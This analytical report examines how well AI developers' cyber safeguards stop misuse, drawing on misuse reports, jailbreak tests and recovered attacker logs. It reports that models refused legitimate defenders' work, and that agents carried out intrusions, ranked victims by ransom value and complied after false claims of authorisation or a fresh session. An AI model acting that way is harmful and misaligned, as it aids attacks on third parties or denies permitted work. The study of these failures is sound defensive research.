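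The later evidence supports the sceptics fairly well on this point, since Anthropic also calls the attacks in its September 2026 report familiar. One exception is GTG-50029, which used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in common website software. The attack worked against at least four sites. Another is GTG-20006, which had agents watch for security products that detected its malicious programs, then alter the programs until the products no longer did. If that works reliably, "existing detections" are less useful than Beaumont assumed. Anthropic says only that such attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory".

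### What Anthropic stands to gain

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that open models would be regulated out of existence. He was replying to Chris Murphy, a US senator who had taken the report seriously, and said Murphy was being manipulated by people seeking "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules of their industry to suit themselves. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had made the same charge against Anthropic in October, before the report came out.

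The simpler version of the argument is that reporting misuse helps sell the product. *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing* (Jones, 2025) claims that a company whose tools criminals are going to use anyway might as well boast about it. Ontinue's *The Scariest Thing About Anthropic Is How Well they make Fear Resonate* says that when a product sounds powerful enough to be dangerous, customers also think it powerful enough to be useful. The full report on GTG-1002 fits this pattern fairly well. It ends by urging security teams to try AI for defence, and mentions that Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the attack.

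The Stack also cited a precedent from 2024, when Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that in Clinton's example the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix. Clinton replied that he had been writing for a broad, non-expert audience.

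An interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, and it is not obvious whether reporting the attackers' success serves Anthropic's interests. Anthropic had to admit that its safeguards had failed and that its product had made things up for a customer. OpenAI also sells powerful models, and a month earlier it had said that attackers were getting no new offensive capabilities from them. LeCun had a stake as well, because Meta released open-weight models. DRJ, a trade journal on disaster recovery, makes the most convincing form of the argument. It says that Anthropic selects and frames real risks in ways that serve its commercial position, and it explicitly says that the problem isn't lying.

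More capable agents don't resolve this objection. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases are the most notable it has found, so they are a deliberately selected sample. It has also published a study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concludes that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. A sample of that size is less exposed to cherry-picking than a few notable cases. But Anthropic identified the accounts and wrote the summaries, so outsiders who suspect its framing still have to rely on both.

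### Why would attackers get better answers?

Tentler's objection bears most directly on safety training. He told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get the models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". He asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time while everyone else put up with "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips".

Part of this is a misunderstanding. Anthropic's 80 to 90% is the share of the work that AI did, not the share of requests that Claude fulfilled. An agent could do nine-tenths of the work in a campaign while failing at most of what it tried. Claude also hallucinated for the attackers, as those invented findings show.

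*Defensive Refusal Bias* shows that models do stonewall legitimate defenders, but that doesn't mean they treat attackers the same way. A model that judges people by how they describe themselves can easily turn away an honest professional and accept a liar. The reported cases also leave out failed attackers, because if Claude had refused an attacker every time, Anthropic would have had no campaign to write about. GTG-1002 can show that some attackers got through, but not that attackers in general have an easier time than Tentler.

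Other critics wondered why a Chinese state group would use Claude. The Grugq, a security researcher, asked why it would need Claude if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that such a group could have built something private, and that using a closely watched American service suggested it wanted to be seen, perhaps as a message to Washington. Klein defended the attribution by pointing to overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and the choice of targets. The operators also mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop work for a Chinese holiday. He said there was further evidence he couldn't share.

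It is now less puzzling that attackers would use Claude when they could download a free model. In 2026 Anthropic found criminals stealing its customers' access keys and using them to run attacks, which gave the criminals free computing and hid their activity behind the customers' names. The thefts suggest that a free model would not have served them as well, although this evidence also comes from Anthropic. Doubts about who sent the instructions don't affect whether Claude followed them.

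### The response to the September 2026 report

The second report drew much less expert criticism in the press. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs mentions accusations that AI companies are generating panic to show how powerful their models are. The only critic of the report he or she quotes is an X user, who wrote that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking meaningful questions.

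The first half of that complaint is out of date for many of the break-ins, but it still holds for most of what the report says about Claude. The user had a point about the media. Shao and CyberScoop both repeat that AI agents did nearly all of the work in the ShinyHunters theft, and neither quotes anyone outside Anthropic on whether this is true. Specialists may have stopped commenting because they now find such accounts believable, or reporters may not have called them.

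## The case that layered safeguards hold misuse down

The attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic says it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, its two most capable lines. This is probably the report's most important claim for anyone who thinks safeguards are holding.

People who hold this view, including the developers, accept that an attacker can sometimes get a model to help. But they argue that the attacker still has to get past the other layers, usually many times in one operation, and that developers put the most safeguards on the models that could do the most damage. They think attackers may still misuse AI, but mostly with weaker models.

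### Why leaky layers might be enough

In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI points out that a serious attack with an agent takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If the attacker needs a separate jailbreak for each exchange, the agent performs worse and the cost rises exponentially. If a disguised request gets through nine times out of ten, the chance that fifty in a row get through is about half of one per cent. Real attackers can try again after a block, so their odds are better, but each failed attempt takes time and gives investigators more to notice.

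A universal jailbreak works on many different prohibited requests without changes, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each request. OpenAI therefore worries much more about universal jailbreaks than about ones that work on a single task.

One layer of safeguards can make up for another's failure, as OpenAI found when it tested the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search. With blocking switched off, an attacker using the jailbreak solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, which is almost the same as the model's normal score. With blocking on, the attacker solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI made further fixes, none. The model itself put up almost no resistance, so the drop came from the other layers. But OpenAI already had this jailbreak, so the final result is only weak evidence of how well the safeguards would stop a new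 one.

### What Anthropic has deployed

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strict safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable's combined protections make it very difficult to misuse.

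Classifiers monitor Fable 5's conversations for dangerous cyber work. When they detect it, the system sends the request to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks with this safeguard. An attacker would therefore gain little cyber capability by choosing Fable 5 over Opus 4.8.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. It aims to block all "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, and all "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing and developing exploits. It also blocks many requests in a third, low-risk category, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic thinks most of these are harmless but blocks them as a safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers should unlock only requests like these. It aims to allow the fourth category, benign work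 such as fixing known flaws.

Some real-time blocking also applies to the weaker models. AppSec Santa (2026), a security site, says it began with the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, found that 560 of them, or 67%, had used AI to develop malicious software. The study period ended in March, before that release, so the accounts show what attackers did under the older safeguards. There is no comparable count for the months since.

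#### Who gets fewer restrictions

Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program for security professionals into three tiers in October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development, but only for organisations. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent.

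All three tiers now include Mythos models, which weakens the claim that Anthropic keeps its strongest models away from attackers. In June, an attacker who wanted Mythos had to belong to a small group of chosen partners or steal access from one of them. Since October, anyone with a paid individual account can apply with a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Approved applicants still face limits on offensive work, but Anthropic now relies much more on identity checks and monitoring, and much less on keeping the number of users small.

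### What OpenAI has deployed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September 2026, although it is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Now that the public can use the model, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on its safeguards.

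The first safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap comes from the test, because OpenAI's attacker models wrote the prompts to beat earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise them.

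Monitors then check the conversation. A fast classifier flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a second model that can reason about OpenAI's policy determines whether to block it. Another classifier reads patterns inside the answering model as it writes and can pause the answer midway. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the combined system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber examples in a deliberately difficult test set, compared with 94.8% for biology.

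OpenAI can also move a suspicious user to a stricter setting in which Astra refuses most dual-use work, or suspend or ban the account in more serious cases. The stricter setting lets OpenAI respond to weak evidence without cutting off someone who may be innocent.

If the model lets through 8.5% of jailbreak attempts and the monitors miss 19.4% of what reaches them, only 1.6% should get past both, provided the layers fail independently. But the two rates come from different models and different tests, and the failures may not be independent. A request that hides its purpose well enough to get past the model may get past the monitors for the same reason. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make such shared failures rarer.

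### No Fable, no Mythos?

Anthropic's statement about its September cases is consistent with safeguards that work, but there are several other ways it could have come about.

The simplest explanation is that attackers had little time. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and the public couldn't use Fable 5 until 9 June. Three days later the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably verify users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July. The public therefore had access to Fable 5 for about 65 days of the nine months, while Mythos 5 was only ever open to approved partners. Anthropic may also need weeks or months to investigate an operation, so the report might not include misuse from August.

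Anthropic also says only that it "found" no such activity, and anyone skilled enough to get past Fable's classifiers would probably be harder than average to catch. The wording leaves it unclear whether the statement covers everything Anthropic investigated or just the cases it published.

If an attacker opened a session with Fable 5 and the classifiers passed his cyber requests to Opus 4.8, Opus did the harmful work. Anthropic doesn't explain how it would count such a case. It could count as a success for the safeguards even if the attacker stole a company's data.

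The wider report includes one exception, in which a group that Anthropic considers malicious used Fable or Mythos-class models for illicit distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's outputs. But the criminal who attacked roughly thirty AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model never got it, which is some evidence that restricted release can work against a determined attacker.

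Even if the statement is completely true, the attackers in these cases still stole party donor records and national identity numbers with the help of models one step below the strongest.

### Outside tests

The results that most challenge this view come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. In December 2025 the UK government reported that AISI could bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the safeguards were improving.

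AISI then tested GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long agent sessions. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI fixed what AISI found each time. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported by launch, and that AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

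| Tester | Model | Time | General failure found? | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GPT-5.5 | Six hours | Yes | Updated, but AISI couldn't verify the final version |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 | Often within hours | Yes, in every round | OpenAI mitigated the reported ones; AISI expects more |
| Four private organisations | GPT-5.6 | More than a month | Not stated | OpenAI mitigated all findings before launch |
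| Four private organisations | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | None that met OpenAI's criteria | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's testers and an outside bounty programme | Fable 5 | More than 1,000 hours | No | Not applicable |
| Amazon researchers | Fable 5 | Not stated | No, a narrow bypass | New classifier blocks it over 99% of the time |

Unlike criminals, AISI's testers could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. An outsider would presumably need longer, though nobody has published a figure for how much. Six hours of expert work would seriously hinder an amateur but not an intelligence service. Whoever finds a universal jailbreak can also share it with people who could never have found it themselves. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended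 systems, which could reduce the need for expert labour.

Astra's clean result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The four private organisations, which also had inside information, found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria. But private organisations had also tested GPT-5.6 for over a month, and AISI still expected to find more jailbreaks after OpenAI had fixed everything they reported. The account of jailbreak testing in Astra's system card lists no AISI test of its cyber safeguards. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and says it has put mitigations in place.

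The best results are for Fable 5. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. SC Media reports that the safeguards blocked every offensive task when testers made no effort to evade them. Anthropic's automated attackers, which tried to evade the safeguards and could retry after a block, succeeded 5.4% of the time. Anthropic cautioned that most of these tasks were simple, and said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

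The same kind of attack succeeded 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. This is arguably the more important number, because Opus is one of the models real attackers were using, and requests that Fable blocks go to Opus 4.8.

#### How bad is a bypass?

The export controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. It said the bypass had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

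CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The Miami Herald reports that the centre approved the new safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Neither account gives the length of the testing or the number of attempts, which makes this verdict hard to compare with AISI's.

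Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond their existing tools, works on more tasks, needs less effort to turn into an attack or is easier to obtain. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they lacked scores zero, regardless of the other factors. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

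This is a sensible way to measure added risk, but a jailbreak's rating can fall because other tools have improved, even if the safeguards are no harder to bypass. That could happen quickly, because AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Stolen keys and hijacked installations

A ban stops an attacker who is using his own account, but it is much less effective against one using a stolen API key, a code that gives software access to a model and bills the use to the key's owner. Banning that account cuts off the victim, and the attacker can switch to another stolen key.

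In the ShinyHunters cases, attackers used one such key for about three weeks. Anthropic says that in that time the attackers compromised a French retail chain, probed another company and continued an attack on a non-profit they had already breached. The key's legitimate owner may have been sending ordinary requests through the same account, which would make the attackers' requests harder to pick out.

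An attacker who controls a programmer's computer may not need to steal a key, because the coding agent there may already be signed in. The requests would then come from a real customer's usual machine, and the customer would already have passed any identity check. There is little evidence that this happens. AppSec Santa describes a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) that looked for Claude Code and Codex files and stole access tokens. This shows that attackers want this kind of access, but not how often they use it for intrusions.

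Real-time blocking still helps in these situations, since a classifier can stop a ransomware request no matter who owns the account. The exception is a stolen account with special permissions. Astra normally completes 2.4% of tasks that involve writing a proof-of-concept exploit, but 92% for users with Daybreak Blue, one of OpenAI's forms of trusted access. Someone who steals such an account gets past both the identity check and much of the blocking. The thief's gain is still limited, since in a separate test of advanced cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue.

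OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities as a threat and requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on stronger account security. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace API keys at least every seven days, and will ban long-lived keys in that tier from 15 December 2026. A seven-day limit would have reduced the three weeks to one, unless the attackers had also stolen the replacement key. But these rules apply only within the verification programme, and thieves can also use ordinary customers' keys.

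### What strictness costs defenders

Fable 5's safeguards activate in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security. Most people using Fable aren't doing security work, so the rate for those who are could be many times higher.

OpenAI's tests of Astra give a better idea of how much the safeguards hinder defenders, because they cover tasks defenders need to do. Writing a proof-of-concept exploit is a normal way to check whether a flaw is dangerous enough to fix first. The completion rate for this task is 2.4% for unverified users, so an unverified defender who asks Astra for an exploit will nearly always fail to get it. For authorised attack exercises, the rate is 7.4% without Daybreak Blue and 76.9% with it. OpenAI has chosen to make verification close to compulsory for this kind of work.

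Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in some new configuration options for Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Claude Code blocked the request as a violation of Anthropic's usage policy. The AppSec Santa writer hit a similar block while analysing the worm that targeted Claude Code. Anthropic lists malware analysis as a benign use for Fable 5, so by that standard this second block was a mistake.

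Other blocks are deliberate. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Tim Becker, a security researcher, repeatedly got errors when he tried to resume exploit-development sessions. Anthropic considers exploit development high-risk and intends to block it for unverified users. A more surprising complaint was that one suspect passage earlier in a conversation could make Claude reject a harmless follow-up, forcing researchers to start again. Explaining themselves may not help, since *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that models more often refused defenders who stated their authorisation.

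Verification is the intended remedy, and both companies have expanded it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported plans to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that more security firms were getting access to the company's cyber models. But the rules exclude some legitimate testers. Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, so a freelance penetration tester without a registered firm is ineligible. A small firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays, and it warns that approved users may still run into blocks.

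The developers keep adjusting which requests their safeguards block. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic loosened the restrictions to let users search source code for vulnerabilities, but still blocked the riskier dual-use requests that Fable 5 had blocked.

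## How often agents refused in recovered attack logs

A coding agent saves a record of each session on the computer where it runs, including the user's requests, the commands the agent ran and sometimes the model's reasoning. If an attacker leaves these records on a machine that others can access, investigators can see how the agent responded without relying on its developer. Several security companies obtained such records in 2026, in which the agents occasionally refused and the attackers usually got around the refusals. This is strong evidence that safeguards fail easily but weak evidence of how often they fail, because most of the records come from attackers who got what they wanted.

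### More than 1,000 sessions from one server

The largest collection of logs with a count of blocks is in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, which the security research group OALABS published in June 2026. A friend of the researchers had discovered an intruder on a server and copied the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. The intruder had been running Claude Code there, and to a limited extent Codex, to attack other companies. The directory held more than 1,000 agent sessions, along with tools and files documenting breaches of at least 14 companies, the same breaches that Fadilpašić reported.

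According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, Claude did almost all the hacking. The attacker gave it vague instructions, and Claude worked out what to look for, wrote code to exploit the weaknesses it found, and collected passwords and data. The researchers concluded that the attacker "did not need to be an expert operator" and only had to falsely describe the work as an authorised security test.

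OALABS counted nine policy violations from Claude (running Opus 4.5) and one from Codex (running GPT-5.2-Codex). That is about one per hundred sessions, and fewer than one per company breached. In Anthropic's own testing, Opus 4.5 had refused all 150 malicious coding requests, though their purpose was presumably more obvious.

Most of the ten blocks came when the attacker asked how to profit from the stolen data. A hired tester has reason to break into a company's systems but not to sell its data, so this request, unlike the earlier ones, gave the agents a clue that the user might not be a tester. By then the attacker already had the data. Rewording the request usually got past the block, and the attacker eventually obtained a list of suggestions that included extortion and selling access to the victims' networks. In one session, Claude ranked the companies by how much ransom their data might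 bring. Nothing in the logs confirms that the attacker made any money.

#### How exact is "ten in 1,000"?

The count of ten probably leaves out some refusals. A "policy violation" seems to be a formal notice that a request has broken the provider's rules, but a model can decline without one. HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI’s Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities* reports that Codex tended to refuse direct hacking tasks more than Claude did. Codex had only one recorded violation, which suggests that some of its refusals never triggered a notice. HEAL Security also mentions refusals when the attacker targeted individuals and families. OALABS doesn't separate classifier blocks from model refusals, so the count doesn't measure how much of the resistance came from safety training.

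The number of sessions is uncertain too. The attacker had copied a Claude Code installation stolen from a software developer onto the server, and the developer's old sessions came with it, so some of the 1,000 may be about website design. If half of them were, the rate of blocks in the attacker's own sessions would be about 2%, which is still very low.

OALABS acknowledges that the models may have been more willing to help because they were older. Both were at least a generation behind the best available, and Opus 4.5 came out before Anthropic began real-time blocking. The logs are therefore a poor guide to how Fable 5 or Astra would respond to the same attacker.

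The researchers ran into several policy violations themselves when they used Claude to build a tool for reading the logs. One of them argued against making models stricter, because that would hinder legitimate testers while attackers could switch to a less restricted model, such as the Chinese model Kimi. His argument would be stronger if this attacker had switched, but the attacker kept going back to stolen copies of Claude, perhaps because it so rarely refused.

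### What Cisco Talos found

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published a study of many attackers, whereas OALABS had studied only one. Talos had collected prompt histories, agents' instruction files and finished attack tools from computers running the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Cursor. Nick Biasini, a senior researcher at Talos, told Axios that the attackers had exposed these files online by mistake (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*).

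Talos found that attackers rarely needed sophisticated tricks. Most of the time they said they had permission, and the model complied. Some said they owned the equipment, and others said they were in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, where a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Talos saw this with every model and platform it looked at. "I was hoping there would be a little bit more protection," Biasini told Axios, but he added that the models also have to support people who do this work for a living.

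The study describes cases but gives no total for attackers or sessions and no refusal rate, so "most of the time" is the researchers' judgement after reading a great many logs.

One Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly told the agent that the work was part of a competition, but the targets appeared to be live services, including platforms that carry surveillance camera footage. The agent took more than 4,200 actions over two very long sessions and found a way to play recordings without an account. An attempt to take over one of the servers failed for technical reasons, not because the agent refused.

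In another case, a man wanted to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses under the name of an old social network. The AI objected that the recipients hadn't signed up for it and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When he replied that they were former users, the AI accepted this and even invented an innocent explanation for file names suggesting that the addresses came from other companies. This was spam, not an intrusion, but it shows that a false claim may overcome a model's sound objection even when the user offers no evidence and the evidence the model already has points against the claim.

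#### When the models pushed back

Talos also found models that objected repeatedly. A man with little knowledge of programming said he was testing the defences of his home network and asked for a tool to flood a target with traffic, which the model built. His requests for changes then made it clear that he was controlling other people's devices, apparently nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model resisted for a long time after that, but he already had the basic tool. The safeguards failed in this case even though the log contains many refusals.

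In several sessions, apparent novices asked for help finding flaws that they could report for money. The models often would not test a company's systems without proof of authorisation. One agreed to confirm certain flaws by reading data but refused to change anything on a live system, whatever the user said about a bug bounty. At other times, models complied after the user repeated the claim.

The agent treated a Portuguese-speaking tester inconsistently over 64 sessions. It wouldn't run someone else's exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and it declined to make a form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, it accepted a short claim of ownership and attacked the site. One of these attacks tried about 1.9 million passwords without success. Some of the tester's work looked like genuine consultancy, so in a few cases the agent may not have been wrong to help.

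Talos found other users whose work appeared entirely legitimate. One had told the agent which systems a bug bounty covered and which were off limits, and the model helped without objecting, as it should have. A low refusal rate is worrying only if the requests were malicious, and even the investigators sometimes couldn't tell whether dual-use requests were.

The most persistent refusals came when a Spanish-speaking attacker was looking for flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade the model, then gave up and switched to an uncensored one. Although the original model's safety training had worked, the attacker used the uncensored model to break into several apps and copy a database with records of more than 1,300 users.

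#### Novices and experts

Talos concluded that what the AI could do for attackers depended largely on their existing skill. Novices could make malicious tools that worked to some extent, but they struggled to repair or improve them. Skilled attackers built systems that surprised the researchers. One toolkit, Hephaestus, could carry out an attack without human intervention, from surveying the target to establishing lasting access. Its operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found almost no sign that the models had refused.

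In these cases, the novices seem to have met more resistance than the experts. That makes sense if experts ask for routine-looking technical work while novices say outright that they want to attack something. But the OALABS attacker, who also wasn't an expert, met very little resistance, so safeguards don't reliably filter out beginners.

For some attackers, we can't tell how often the AI refused. Talos recovered tools, logs and instruction files from a French-speaking operator who had collected data from 54 targets, but none of the operator's conversations with the AI. The AI may have helped readily or only after a long argument.

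### The intrusions into Mexican agencies

Among the attacks whose logs were recovered, the one with the most serious reported damage is a campaign against the Mexican government from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found the attacker's records on servers the attacker controlled. Gambit published a first account on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science.

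Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that the attacker entered 1,088 prompts in 34 sessions and that the AI ran 5,317 commands in response, about five per prompt. OALABS had about thirty times as many sessions for an attacker who breached 14 companies. Sessions vary a great deal in length, which is another reason to be careful with per-session rates.

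Claude at first refused to help an attacker who claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story. Claude became suspicious when the instructions included covering up traces, and replied, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions." This was good reasoning based on the content of the request, as Linder and colleagues recommend. The attacker then stopped arguing and changed approach, and Claude complied.

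The new approach kept working from one session to the next, so the attacker didn't need to repeat it. This affects refusal counts, because if an attacker gets past the safeguards once and the effect lasts for thirty sessions, the log contains thirty sessions of compliance but only one real test of the safeguards.

Anthropic's response makes this case unusually strong evidence on the question of compliance. After investigating, the company said that the attacker had kept probing until a jailbreak worked and that Claude still refused some later demands. It also banned the accounts. Unlike in the GTG-1002 case, outsiders found the records, and Anthropic confirmed the central point even though it reflected poorly on the company.

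OpenAI's account is harder to reconcile with Gambit's. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports that the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude stopped helping, and Check Point Research describes stolen data going through GPT-4.1 for analysis. OpenAI said its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. Both could be true, because a model might refuse requests that sound like hacking and still summarise records from a stolen server, which looks like office work. If so, OpenAI's statement leaves out important help that its model gave the attacker in analysing stolen data.

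Gambit also asked Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, to examine the attack on the water utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files from the attack, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos confirmed a serious break-in to the utility's office network in January 2026. Although the attacker had shown no interest in industrial systems, Claude then picked out a server connected to them and tried many passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had reached the industrial systems. Dragos was reading material that Gambit had recovered, so its analysis is a useful check on Gambit's interpretation but not a second source of evidence.

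#### What is still in dispute

Accounts differ on how many victims and attackers there were. In March, ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* (2026) reported at least ten government agencies as victims, including a financial institution. Later accounts, including Check Point Research's, report nine. Check Point Research describes a single operator, while Live Science describes a small group.

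Some of the alleged victims deny that they were breached. Mexico's electoral institute told Bloomberg that it had found no breach or unauthorised access in recent months. The state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems and said that only federal networks were affected. SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* also reports a denial from the tax authority. Gambit's April report still lists Jalisco as a victim, according to the security company SOCRadar.

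The denials deserve some weight, but an organisation that has found no breach may have missed it. Check Point Research notes that the victims' own defences didn't uncover any of the operations in its digest. Gambit's claims also need to be treated with care. It announced $61 million in funding alongside its first account. That account's 195 million taxpayer records exceed Mexico's population of roughly 130 million, so they presumably include companies, dead people or duplicates.

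CovertSwarm, a security testing company, objected that Gambit had blurred the difference between Claude suggesting passwords to try and Claude obtaining real ones. It also asked whether anyone had tested the attack plans that Claude wrote. The count of commands in the April report partly answers this, but a command can fail, and Claude has a record of overstating its results.

None of this casts much doubt on whether Claude complied, but it is still unclear how many agencies the attacker got into and how much data they actually took from each. The bans may not have ended the attacks, because Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has tracked related activity into June 2026.

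### Refusals that a new session undid

Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* covers a later Gambit report, from August 2026, on three unrelated campaigns. In one campaign, a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, during intrusions into six organisations in late June. During one intrusion, Claude refused to continue because it was working on a live system and nobody had confirmed the owner's permission. The operator then opened a new session, claimed to have authorisation and repeated the request, and Claude complied.

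It is hard to see what more the model could have done in the session where it refused. But the refusal delayed the attacker by perhaps only a few minutes, because the new session had no memory of the old one. Claude refused one of two identical requests, a compliance rate of 50%, yet the attacker got everything he asked for. Anthropic's account-wide monitoring evidently didn't stop him in time.

The other two campaigns provide less evidence about refusals. The operator of Zerofot, a scheme for harvesting passwords and access keys, built its main tool with Codex and Claude Code after falsely telling Codex that the work was an authorised exercise. Between 5 April and 23 May, the scheme collected 2,975 working credentials from 1,742 computers. The third campaign used attack software that uses suggestions from a model made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so it is a weak test of the safeguards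 on Claude or Codex.

Gambit found the same pattern of restarts in the records of another ransomware group, Aur0ra. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) reports that Gambit found 28 chat sessions with Cursor's agent on an exposed server. The sessions cover work against ten organisations between 8 April and 21 May. When the agent refused, the attackers started a new conversation and repeated their false claim that the work was a legitimate test. Many commands failed at first, and the attackers refined their instructions until some worked. Reuters reviewed the data and independently identified six of the victims, which makes this one of the better-checked cases. Eyal Sela of Gambit guessed that the agent had made the attackers 30 to 50% faster.

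Some attackers may never have faced a refusal. Check Point Research reports that the operators of Bissa, a scanning system with more than 900 confirmed victims, used Claude to understand and repair their own software and to pick out the most valuable results. The investigators documented no jailbreak. A model given only faulty code to repair may have no grounds to refuse.

### The attackers who leave no logs

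Check Point Research notes that every operation in its digest was discovered through an attacker's mistake or an AI provider's monitoring. The cases from OALABS, Talos and Gambit also depended on attackers leaving files where others could find them. Attackers whom the safeguards stop at the beginning have no victims and no stolen server full of logs, so investigators are unlikely to find them.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people try to use a coding agent for an intrusion. The safeguards stop 80 of them, who give up and leave no logs. The other 20 get through, and investigators recover 50 sessions from each, or 1,000 in total. Ten of these sessions, or 1%, contain a block. Anyone who had only the logs would think the safeguards stop almost nothing, although they stopped 80% of the attackers.

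If the safeguards had stopped only 20 people, and the other 80 had left the same kind of logs, the share of sessions with a block would still be 1%. The figure is the same whether the safeguards are good or bad, so we can't use it to judge them.

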